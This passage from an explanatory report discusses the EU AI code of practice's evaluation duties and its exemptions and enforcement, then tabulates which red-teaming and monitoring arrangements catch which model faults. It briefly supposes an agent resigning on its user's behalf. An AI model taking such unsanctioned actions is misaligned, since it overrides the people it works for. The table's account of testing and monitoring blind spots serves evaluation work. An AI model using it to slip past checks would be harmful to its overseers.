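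The code also requires companies to fix some faults. A company that judges a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. Outside evaluators who test a released model may publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

A company can avoid outside evaluation in two ways. If it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, it may go ahead but must allow for the added uncertainty. It can also skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This requires that the company foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the model score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and that the company know of no difference that would foreseeably increase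 the risk. These conditions depend on benchmarks and on what the company can foresee, so a model with an unforeseen fault could meet all of them.

The rules also leave out many of the failures that ordinary users encounter. They apply to models, not whole products, although companies must consider any effects of the software around a model that they can reasonably foresee. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. An agent that resigns on its user's behalf would probably not count as a systemic risk.

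The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response.

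Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results. The Commission's power to test models could help, but only if its staff can design tests that the company did not think of.

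### Which arrangement finds which faults

The main arrangements cover different faults, so a developer that can afford more than one should choose those that make up for each other's gaps:

| Arrangement | Faults it can find | Faults it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks, run often | Known faults that return after an update | Anything that is not on the list |
| One outside audit with adaptive attackers | Faults already present in that version, including some that the developer's team overlooks | Faults from later updates, new uses and attacks invented afterwards |
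| Audit before every release | Faults that an update introduces | Problems that develop between releases as users and attackers change |
| Continuous adaptive testing by employees | New faults of the kinds the team knows how to look for | Faults in the team's shared blind spots |
| Competitions and bounties | Unusual attacks that only a few people would think of | Harms that the organisers did not set as a target |
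| Embedded outside evaluators | Faults in internal models, monitoring and procedures | Faults hidden by assumptions they come to share with employees |
| Monitoring and random review after release | Failures in real use, including some that nobody imagined | Failures that reviewers do not recognise, and any harm done before the review |
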